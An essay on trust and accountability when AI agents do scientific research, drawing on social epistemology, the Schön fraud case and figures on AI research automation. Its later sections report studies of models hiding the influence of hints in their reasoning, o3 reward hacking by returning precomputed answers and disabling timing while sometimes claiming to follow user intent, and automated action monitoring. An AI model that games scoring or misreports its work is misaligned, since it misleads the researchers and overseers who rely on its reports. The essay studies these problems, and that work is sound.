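# Trust and accountability when AI agents produce knowledge

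## The basic terms, and the research that AI agents now do

Trust and accountability in research belong to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another. Scientists constantly build on work they have not checked and often could not check, and most philosophers in the field think this is usually reasonable. It is reasonable partly because the people who did the work are accountable for it. Colleagues can question them, journals can retract their papers and universities can dismiss them. AI systems now search the literature, analyse data, write code and draft papers, and it is far from obvious how any of those pressures could apply to them.

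### Dependence, trust and reliance

Suppose a biologist is studying how tumours respond to a drug. A statistician colleague analyses her data and reports that forty genes change their activity after treatment. The biologist does not know his method well enough to spot a subtle error, but she plans her next experiment, a year of work, around those genes.

The biologist is epistemically dependent, which means that she accepts a claim on the strength of someone else's work and neither has the grounds for it nor can check them herself. John Hardwig opened the modern philosophical discussion of epistemic dependence in 1985. Some people depend on others' work only because they lack time. A second statistician could repeat the analysis in a free week, but the biologist could not repeat it however long she had. The philosopher Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based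 science*, follows Susann Wagenknecht in calling dependence like the biologist's opaque.

When the biologist accepts the forty genes, she is counting on the statistician's skill and also on his honesty. She assumes that he did not invent numbers, drop inconvenient samples or pass off an hour's careless work as a week's. Annette Baier's 1986 test, which Koskinen reports as widely accepted, distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Someone who trusts a person can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed. If the statistician made up the numbers, he has wronged the biologist, but a freezer that fails overnight and ruins her samples has not, however furious she may be.

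Reliance is dependence on a person or thing to perform as expected. Trust is dependence on someone who can betray that trust and whom others can hold responsible. Some philosophers use "trust" less strictly, and Koskinen arranges the competing accounts from "thick" to "thin". Baier's account is very thick because it holds that those who trust depend on another's goodwill. On Philip Nickel's thin account, to trust something is to believe that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it, so people can trust machines. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope.

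The climber may feel something like trust in her rope, and may even feel betrayed if it breaks. Koskinen replies that this feeling is irrelevant in science, where the question is whether a researcher is justified in depending on something. She argues for the thick sense of trust because collaborators who cannot check one another's work are exposed to fraud and recklessness as well as error, and using the same word for ropes and colleagues hides that exposure.

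The biologist could instead use an AI agent in place of the statistician. She would describe her data and her question to it in the evening, and in the morning she would find a report with forty genes, the code and a discussion of the method. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a set of interviews with the company's researchers and engineers, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva similarly predicts that scientists will start the day by reviewing the analyses their agents ran overnight.

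The biologist's dependence is as opaque as before. She can rely on the agent, and she may have good grounds to, such as a record of correct results on data where she already knew the answer. But if it dropped three inconvenient samples, she would have a bad analysis, just as she would from a dishonest colleague, yet it is hard to say that anyone would have betrayed her.

### What "responsible" can mean

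The statistician is responsible for his analysis in more than one way. David Shoemaker argued in a 2011 article in the journal *Ethics* that moral responsibility has three distinct senses, disagreeing with philosophers who treated it as a single thing.

- Attributability: the act reflects what the person is like or cares about. The statistician skips the tedious quality checks because he would rather be fast than right, and the shortcut is his in a way that a slip during a fever would not be.
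- Answerability: others may properly ask the person for his reasons, and he can give them. The biologist asks why three samples are missing, and he explains that the tubes leaked.
- Accountability: others may properly blame the person, impose a sanction or require him to make good. He removed the samples because they spoiled the result, and hid it. His colleagues blame him, and he owes them a correction.

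Legal liability is separate from blame and depends on what a court can order. Suppose a drug company licensed the forty genes, lost money and sued. In many legal systems, the court could make the university pay for what its employee did in his job, even if nobody else at the university did anything wrong. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable. For example, a colleague who ignores a reasonable request to recheck his numbers deserves reproach, but that alone is unlikely to lead to a court case.

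The senses of accountability usually occur together in a human colleague, which is why everyday speech needs only one word for them. With an AI agent, one can be present without the others. If the biologist asks an agent why three samples are missing, it will write a paragraph that reads like a reason, perhaps a good one, but that paragraph doesn't give her anyone to blame or anyone who owes her a correction.

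### What makes an AI system an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing actions and using tools without a person approving each step. A chatbot answers a question and stops, and the person who asked decides what to do next. Google DeepMind describes an agent as a system that breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel (some of them subordinate agents), calls databases and other software, and looks for its own errors as it works. The same language model can be used in a chatbot or an agent. Much of the difference is in the "scaffolding", the code that engineers wrap around the model to give it memory, structure and access to tools.

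The contrast with an instrument is more important for the biologist. A DNA sequencer does one kind of job, and a scientist decides what goes in and what to make of the output. The overnight agent decided how to clean the data, which samples to exclude, which of several models to fit and which to report. Torsten Wilholt, as Koskinen recounts, argues that research is full of trade-offs between values and risks, and that collaborators must trust one another to make them acceptably. For example, somebody has to decide whether missing a gene is worse than falsely reporting one. The makers of a sequencer settle most such questions before they ship it, but an agent settles them case by case while the biologist is asleep.

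Engineers and philosophers use the word "agent" differently, which causes some confusion. When Koskinen writes that AI applications are not agents, she means that they cannot take responsibility for what they do. (Her main examples, in 2023, were simulations and image classifiers.) In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an "epistemic AI agent" by its function, as a system that pursues goals to do with knowledge without sustained human input and whose actions shape what other people come to know. They leave open whether such a system has justified beliefs. An overnight analysis program can easily be an agent in their sense but not in Koskinen's, and the difficulty arises because such a program can shape what people know without being able to take responsibility for it.

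### How much research agents do in late 2026

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how much work agents do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that the existing data are mostly capability benchmarks, which test what a model can do and may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. In September 2026 two leading developers published self-reported figures about their laboratories, each using its own definitions.

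In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI claims that it now has an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. This ratio measures activity rather than results, since an agent can run for eight hours and achieve nothing.

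Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. The remaining successful tasks had no intervention, but this does not mean that someone checked them and found nothing to correct. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI states that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It calls its measurements preliminary.

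The same document gives a small example similar to the biologist's case. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance has dropped in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI says this is because agents are good at this kind of troubleshooting. If so, researchers are now asking agents for help they would have asked colleagues for.

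*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. This is level AL4 on a scale by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The 26% is for August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90%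 of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close human direction. Anthropic put none of the measured work at AL5.

Anthropic built the index behind the 26% figure from its own records, such as office chat messages on Slack, and the figure does not mean that Claude chose a quarter of the company's research questions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Comparing the 26% with OpenAI's figures also cannot show which company has automated more, because Anthropic's figure is a share of work, while OpenAI's describe running time and the need for help.

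In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and according to Mint they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

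Newer evidence about the pace of progress comes from METR, an outside non-profit evaluator that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. It also warns that the benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain. Staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, and much less through work that AI does alone. In informal polls, employees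 estimated their own speed-up at around twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

This outside check, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Like the biologist, the public must therefore take much of the assessment on trust. But METR consists of people with reputations, and critics can press them for an explanation.

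Some company claims also carry legal weight. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public. The threshold is roughly double the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Investors can sue over a false statement in an S-1, so outsiders can hold the company accountable for this claim in a way they mostly cannot for a blog post.

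Outside AI research, the best-known example is Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent that directs other agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Their answer, which they had not yet published, was that some of the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five hypotheses and ranked his team's first. He suspected that someone had got into his computer and wrote to Google, which assured him that the system had not seen his results. That does not settle how much of the answer could already be inferred from published papers, which Co-Scientist can search.

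Gary Peltz of Stanford University used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis. He chose two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the fibrosis and promoted regeneration. Both stories are Google DeepMind's account of its own product, and two successes chosen by the developer are weak evidence of how often the system fails. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the project, openly acknowledges that it does fail. He says that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate a whole output, and that finding it can take a scientist with deep expertise.

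Penadés could recognise a right answer because his team had already spent most of a decade reaching it, and Peltz could test the agent's suggestions in liver cells. The biologist cannot check her forty genes until her year of experiments is over. If the statistician had given her the list, she could have questioned him in the meantime, and he would have risked his career by deceiving her. What justifies her reliance on an agent that nobody can hold to account?

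## How accountability between people made trust in research reasonable

Experimental scientists have always had to decide whether to believe strangers. The founders of the Royal Society of London took the motto *Nullius in verba*, "on no man's word", and urged one another to rely only on reason and their own experience, but nobody could have worked that way. When Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, wrote that he had seen vast numbers of little animals swimming in pond water, few of the Society's fellows had a microscope good enough to check, so they had to decide whether to believe him.

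### A gentleman's word

In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), the historian and sociologist Steven Shapin argued that the fellows borrowed a solution from polite society. Many English people of the time thought that merchants lied for profit and that common people were too poor to be independent. A gentleman was rich enough not to need to lie, and he risked his honour if he did. Anyone who openly doubted his word was calling him a liar and could expect to be challenged to a duel. Shapin's main example is Robert Boyle, a wealthy earl's son and the leading English experimenter of his day. People trusted his reports partly because of who he was.

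Leeuwenhoek was not a gentleman. He asked eight respected local people, mostly clergymen and lawyers, to vouch for his claim to have seen little animals, as the historian Keith Thomas recounts in *A Social History of Truth* (London Review of Books, 1994), his essay on the book of the same name. The witnesses had no technical expertise, but each risked their good name if he had made the animals up.

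The same reasoning works without duels. Suppose a man would gain G from a false report, others would expose him with probability p, and he would lose L if exposed. He can expect to lose by lying if p × L is greater than G. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, the disgrace has to be more than ten times as bad as the lie is useful. A reader who can roughly judge those three quantities has some reason to trust the report, even if she knows nothing about microscopes. She should trust a report much less if its author has nothing to lose or if nobody will ever test the claim. The threat of exposure also doesn't prevent honest error, since a man who has misread his instrument will willingly stake his honour on the reading.

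Thomas thinks that Shapin's history goes beyond the evidence. Writers of the period associated candour with simple people as often as with high rank, and courtiers were notorious flatterers. In one of Shapin's stories, deep-sea divers claimed to feel no extra weight under water, but Boyle preferred the evidence of a mathematician who had lowered pewter bottles into the sea and pulled them up with their sides crushed. Shapin treats this as a gentleman discounting the word of common people, but Boyle was right and gave plausible reasons for his choice.

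Historians have also proposed other origins for the fellows' standards. Barbara Shapiro argues that English science took its idea of a "fact" from the law, according to Punt's review of her book, both titled *A Culture of Fact*. Schuster (2020), in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'*, argues that Boyle accepted or rejected reports mainly by whether they fitted his theory of matter. The Royal Society's fellows also repeated, retested and witnessed experiments before accepting them, a routine that owed little to manners.

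Theory could also override that routine. In the Society's metals project of 1679–80, Robert Hooke set out to show that a mixture of metals is denser than the average of its ingredients. When a mixture of tin and lead came out lighter than he thought it should, he declared that this challenged Archimedes, and the fellows let him disregard the result.

In *The Epistemology of Testimony*, the philosopher Lipton (1998) doubts that gentlemen had more to lose by lying than other people did. A master's independence might let him get away with a falsehood that would have serious consequences for a servant. Boyle depended on paid assistants who ran his experiments, and he often had to take their word with no gentleman to vouch for it. Lipton suspects that gentlemen, like divers, trusted one another largely because they dealt with one another repeatedly and could learn who was reliable. He adds that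 people must have hidden their disagreements because contradicting a gentleman was so risky.

Any system of accountability needs to let people disagree safely. The threat of a duel discourages people from questioning a report, so it protects liars as well as honest men. Repeated dealings and public retesting let people expose a false report without risking their lives. Shapin probably overrated gentility, but his critics' alternatives also depend on people facing consequences for false reports.

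### Why a team's results rest on its members' character

Reputation works most easily among people who know one another. Modern research often involves far more people than can know one another, and *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) showed how much of that research each person has to accept from others.

Hardwig starts with two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could never follow A's evidence. B's reasons are evidence that A knows what he is talking about. Learning that A has evidence does not make the case for the claim itself any stronger.

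B can try to check A's credentials by asking another expert, C, but Hardwig concludes that this only extends B's dependence, since he now relies on C as well. Hardwig also observes that an expert's bias or bad faith matters more to a layman than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the expert's arguments and find him out, while the layman mostly has to accept them. B therefore benefits a great deal if A has competent peers who are paying attention.

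Scientists are in B's position even within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which measured how readily high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then worked through more than two million photographs and 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not know where a given number in the paper came from. None of them could have revised the theory if the results called for it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

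In a simplified version of Hardwig's example, A knows one premise and B knows another. C accepts A's premise without the evidence for it and draws a conclusion. D combines that conclusion with B's premise to reach the published result. If this is the only route to the result, nobody holds all the evidence for it. Hardwig argues that either D can know the result without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

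On either view, one dishonest member can ruin the result without D noticing. Hardwig drew the consequence in a 1991 article. As Koskinen quotes him, the trustworthiness of a community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". D's grounds for believing the result can be no better than D's grounds for thinking that A, B and C were competent, careful and honest. (The philosopher Edouard Machery denies that science needs trust, but most of his colleagues side with Hardwig.)

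*Epistemic Trust in Science* (Wilholt, 2013) describes trade-offs in method that competence and honesty do not settle. Suppose the biologist's statistician tested 20,000 genes for a response to the drug. If the drug did nothing and he reported every gene that passed the common 5% significance threshold, he would report about 1,000 genes. A threshold strict enough to remove nearly all of those would also remove real but weak responses. More samples would reduce both problems but cost more money.

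The statistician can't use a formula to decide which mistake is worse, because that depends on what people will do with the list. Shared conventions make his choice easier to trust. If the field has agreed on a threshold, he has less room to choose, and colleagues will ask him to explain any departure from it.

Someone has to hold researchers to such conventions. In a 2011 passage that Koskinen quotes, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg wrote that we depend on a "wide network of people who 'police' our epistemic communities". This network includes referees, editors, examiners and colleagues on misconduct committees. But the biologist usually can't tell whether a referee read the paper closely or skimmed it, so she has to trust them too. Shapin gives an everyday example, which History News Network repeats. He could have doubted the label on a bottle of ethanol and tested the liquid, but the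 test would have made him depend on more people.

### What each institution contributes

Institutions let people trust authors they have never met. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that people accept one another's imperfect explanations because unreliable people lose credibility, communities can exclude those who commit misconduct, and anyone can ask a follow-up question. Each of the main institutions provides a different part of this accountability.

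| Support | Main effect | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Deters, and excludes informally | Colleagues stop hiring, citing and collaborating with people whose results they doubt |
| Training | Excludes, and deters to some extent | Examiners turn away people who cannot do the work; supervisors teach the rest what counts as cheating |
| Refereeing | Detects | Experts look for errors that are visible in the manuscript |
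| Retraction | Excludes the paper | Editors withdraw their endorsement, which also embarrasses the authors |
| Misconduct proceedings | Detect and exclude | Investigators demand notebooks and raw data; employers can dismiss the offender |
| Loss of funding | Deters and excludes | Funders refuse applications, often for a fixed number of years |
| Professional licences | Deter and exclude | Regulators stop a doctor or engineer from practising |
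| Contracts | Compensate and deter | A client or funder can claim money back for work that breaches the agreement |

Refereeing is more recent than its prestige suggests. The Royal Society began commissioning written reports on papers in the 1830s, but many editors elsewhere continued to decide alone or consult whomever they liked. *Nature* published the structure of DNA in 1953 without sending the paper to referees and, according to Mo, made outside refereeing mandatory in 1973. Before then, readers relied more on the author's standing, the editor's judgement and what other laboratories found afterwards. Referees also see only the manuscript, so they can catch a missing control or a bad inference but generally have to assume that the author made the measurements.

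Exclusion can come very late. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The journal did not retract it until 2010, so for twelve years parents were deciding about vaccination while the paper was still in the published record. Also in 2010, the British medical regulator struck Wakefield off the register. It could do this because he was a licensed doctor, and would not have had the same power over a biologist without a medical degree.

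Compensation is rarer still and does not necessarily go to the people who relied on the work. In 2019 Duke University agreed to pay $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal grants. The settlement did not repay other scientists for experiments they had planned around the data. If the biologist loses a year to forty invented genes, she will probably get an apology and a correction.

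### The case of Jan Hendrik Schön

Schön was a young German physicist at Bell Labs, the American industrial laboratory where physicists had invented the transistor. Around 2000 he began reporting astonishing results with electronic devices made from organic crystals and, later, from single layers of molecules. In 2001 his name appeared on a new paper about every eight days, and he won several prizes.

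The early safeguards did not stop Schön's fraud. The University of Konstanz had awarded him a doctorate. *Science* and *Nature* sent his papers to referees and published one after another. Bertram Batlogg, the distinguished physicist who led the research, co-authored many of them and so lent them his reputation, much as prominent citizens of Delft had done for Leeuwenhoek. Other laboratories tried to repeat the results and failed. But a failed attempt can always mean that the second team lacks the first team's skill or materials, and for a long time many physicists explained the failures that way.

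In the spring of 2002, physicists outside Bell Labs, among them Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell, noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments had identical noise, the random jitter in a measurement. Two devices should never produce the same pattern of noise. The referees of a single paper had little chance of spotting this because the matching graphs were in separate papers. Bell Labs appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford to investigate.

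In September 2002, the committee reported that it had found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it considered. Schön had reused data from one experiment to represent another and had presented curves calculated from mathematical functions as measurements. He had kept no systematic laboratory notebooks, and he had deleted nearly all his original data files, which he said was because his computer lacked storage. He had no working devices left. He admitted to errors but insisted that he had observed the effects. Once people with authority over him asked for his evidence, it took only a few months to establish that he couldn't produce it.

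The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct, but found that none of them had witnessed any of the most significant measurements. The fellows of the Royal Society had treated such witnessing as a routine precaution. The committee asked whether Batlogg had been critical enough of such extraordinary results, but left the question open because physicists had no agreed standard for a co-author's responsibilities. Unlike the biologist, Batlogg had the expertise to observe the measurements in the laboratory himself.

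The sanctions were heavy once they began. Bell Labs dismissed Schön at once. *Science* retracted eight of his papers and *Nature* seven. In 2004 Germany's main research funder barred him from applying for grants for eight years, and Konstanz revoked his doctorate, although nobody had found fraud in the thesis. He challenged that decision in the German courts for a decade and lost. The groups that had spent months or years trying to build on his results had no obvious way to recover the time or the money.

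### How often institutions catch misconduct

Schön was conspicuous because he claimed spectacular results in a crowded field and reused the same noise in data from different experiments. A researcher who makes an unexciting result look slightly better than it is runs a much smaller risk of being caught, and surveys suggest that researchers do this fairly often.

In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), Daniele Fanelli pooled surveys that asked scientists about their own and their colleagues' conduct. About 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once, and about 14% said they had seen a colleague do so. The true share could lie between the two figures, because people probably under-report their own offences and several witnesses may be describing the same offender. In a large Dutch survey published in 2022, Gowri Gopalakrishna and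 colleagues used a questioning technique that hides individual answers. They estimated that about 4% of researchers had committed fabrication and about 4% falsification in the previous three years.

Formal findings of misconduct are far rarer. The Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the American public health agencies, typically makes around ten a year. The largest of those agencies, the National Institutes of Health, supports roughly 300,000 researchers. If 2% of them have fabricated or falsified something, that is 6,000 people, against about 300 findings in thirty years, so an offender would have about a one-in-twenty chance of a formal finding. This estimate is crude, because Fanelli's surveys covered many countries and fields and universities deal with some cases quietly. The real chance could also be lower, since many more than 300,000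 people pass through the system in thirty years.

The penalties are severe for researchers whom the Office does find guilty. Andrew Stern and colleagues reported in 2014 that these researchers typically published about 90% fewer papers afterwards. Even so, if the chance of exposure is one in twenty, the loss has to be more than twenty times the gain to make cheating not worth the risk. The loss may be that large for an established statistician who would gain one more paper, but it may well not be for a young researcher who will have no career without a striking result.

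Fear of punishment therefore cannot be the only reason most scientists say they have never invented data. Training, habit and conscience must also matter a good deal, as Hardwig's emphasis on character suggests. For most of her year of experiments, the biologist depends on the statistician being someone who would not cheat her.

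## Why an AI agent cannot answer for what it does

When the biologist asks her statistician why three samples are missing, he may give her a wrong answer without lying, because people often don't know what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

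Reputation, sanctions and questioning make such explanations acceptable from people, but Mo argues that none of these works on an AI agent. The agent has no reputation to protect and no career that colleagues could end. The biologist can question it, but its answers may not reflect how it reached its result, and it suffers nothing if they are wrong.

Mo makes an exception for results that people can justify in some other way. In 2021, neural networks at DeepMind found patterns in the mathematics of knots that suggested conjectures, which mathematicians then proved. Nobody needed to know how the networks had found the patterns because the proofs did not depend on it, but the biologist has nothing like a proof for her forty genes.

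Mo's three pressures also do not always occur together. An editor can question an anonymous referee whose public reputation is not at risk, and a court can fine a company that has no conscience. A slightly longer list makes it easier to see what an agent lacks and what engineers could supply.

### Five conditions for holding a contributor to account

- Lasting identity: a record of good or bad work can attach to the same contributor over time.
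- Actual reasons: the contributor can explain what it did, and the explanation is reasonably accurate.
- Sensitivity to sanction: the prospect of a penalty changes what the contributor does.
- A stake: the contributor has something to lose, or something with which to make good the damage.
- Standing: some institution has the authority to judge the contributor and enforce its decision.

The table applies these conditions to six contributors. The last is an imaginary agent that a company has frozen in one version and registered under one name. An account holding $100,000 pays users if an agreed arbitrator finds that the agent misreported its work.

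| Contributor | Lasting identity | Actual reasons | Sensitivity to sanction | A stake | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | Yes | Mostly | Yes | A career, but little money | University, funders, courts |
| Anonymous referee | Only to the editor | If the editor asks | Weak | Future invitations | The journal |
| Corporation | Yes, unless it dissolves | Through staff and documents | Through its managers | Money and licences | Courts and regulators |
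| Child of eight | Yes | Partly | Mainly to parents and teachers | Very little | Family and school |
| Today's agent | Weak | Unreliable | Mostly through training | Nothing of its own | None of its own |
| Bonded agent | Yes | Unreliable | Depends on its training | The bond, which is the company's money | The arbitrator, by contract |

When referees are anonymous, holding them to account falls almost entirely to the editor. In 2019 the journal *Bioinformatics* reported that it had banned a referee who kept asking authors to add dozens of citations, mostly to the referee's own papers. The editors could do this because they knew the referee's name, but the authors didn't know it and so couldn't warn anyone else.

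A corporation does well on the list even though it has no feelings, which suggests that a contributor need not be a human being. But it does well because the people who manage it worry about fines and their own jobs, and they change what the company does.

An adult often answers for what a child says. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) retells Philip Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter does the talking in the shop, but responsibility for what she says traces back to her father. Parents still scold and praise children for what they say, partly to help them become people who can answer for themselves.

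Today's agents have a weak identity because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copy that dropped the biologist's samples usually keeps no memory of the job afterward. Mo points out that developers can also change the model behind a product name without telling users, so an agent's good record may belong to a system that nobody runs any more.

Engineers could fix this fairly easily by freezing a version, signing its outputs cryptographically and publishing its results on test data. A frozen model's record might be better evidence than a person's, since the model will not become tired or desperate for a job. But the record would still provide little evidence of how the model behaves with different instructions or tools.

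### Whether a model's stated reasons are its actual ones

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, in what is called a "chain of thought". If that text faithfully recorded what produced the answer, the biologist could read it to learn why the samples went missing. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does. It recounts cases in which models used a hint in a question to answer it but denied seeing the hint, much as the shoppers denied that position had influenced them.

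Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours one of the options. They then take the cases where the hint changed the answer and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

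*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. Over 41,832 runs, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Three methods of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

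The biologist is more likely to read an agent's final report than its working. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a reader who sees only the report will miss most of the acknowledgements.

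A research agent gets much of its information from tools, such as file searches and databases, and its working may be least informative about how it uses that information. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put the user's leanings either in the user's message or, in identical words, in a file returned by a tool. They then checked whether the model stated in its working that it had decided to tailor its answer to those leanings.

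All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the leanings came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the leanings from raw emails or browsing history than when they could read a summary. If the biologist's files include an email in which she hopes that a favourite gene will respond, an agent could lean towards that gene without recording that it did.

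The experiment cannot show how often this happens. Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the planted leanings, but there were only two sides to choose from, so many may have matched by coincidence. In those cases, the model's working would not mention tailoring the answer, because the model had not tailored it. The difference between messages and tools is stronger evidence, because the wording was the same in both.

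Models may describe what they did more accurately than why they did it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program instead returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, and disabled part of the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks where it had cheated, o3 reliably said it had done what the user wanted.

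METR also found open descriptions of cheating in the chains of thought that its classifier had flagged. But because the classifier read the chains of thought, it could easily have missed cheating that wasn't described in them. Young cites a more worrying result from Chen and colleagues, who found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

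Later models can do better if developers train them to report their own misconduct. In December 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a "confession". They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the answer, an arrangement rather like offering a witness immunity. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. A confession tells the biologist more about what the agent did, but she still has no way to penalise the agent.

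People may not explain themselves more accurately than models do. No shopper mentioned the position of the stockings, a worse result than any model's in Young's study. The statistician can probably explain dropping three samples better than the shoppers could explain their choice, because his decision was more deliberate. But the biologist can also ask for his notebook, compare his story with what he told a colleague and ask him again next month. He knows that she can do this and that it would go badly for him if she found his explanation was false. Mo therefore seems right that people's explanations are acceptable much more because of the pressures people are under than because they know their own minds.

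### What an agent could lose

A postdoc who knew that her supervisor would regard a shortcut as cheating would usually avoid it. METR tested whether o3 would do the same by adding various instructions to one task and running each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR accepts that the scenario looked contrived and that o3 might act differently if the stakes seemed real.

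People who tried METR's tasks could earn more money for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. Being watched does not seem to affect models dependably. When Gema and colleagues told their models that someone would monitor their reasoning, the gap between messages and tools changed by at most 7 percentage points.

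Citing METR's work, Mo reports that cheating was 43 times more common when agents could see how their work would be scored, and she expects research agents to chase citations and benchmarks in the same way. But METR compared two sets of tasks, and suggests the visible scoring code as only one possible reason for the difference. The tasks with visible scoring may also have been harder.

Models do respond to training, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. In Butlin and Viebahn (2025), *AI assertion*, two philosophers consider whether that amounts to sanctioning them. As Williams and Bayne set out their view, a system is open to sanction only if three things are true:

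- The people it deals with keep track of its credibility.
- It is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for it.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots meet the first requirement and that some may meet the second, because human ratings shape them during training. They deny that losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. The thermometer responds to complaints, but nobody would say that its users had sanctioned it, because it has no interests they could harm. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests.

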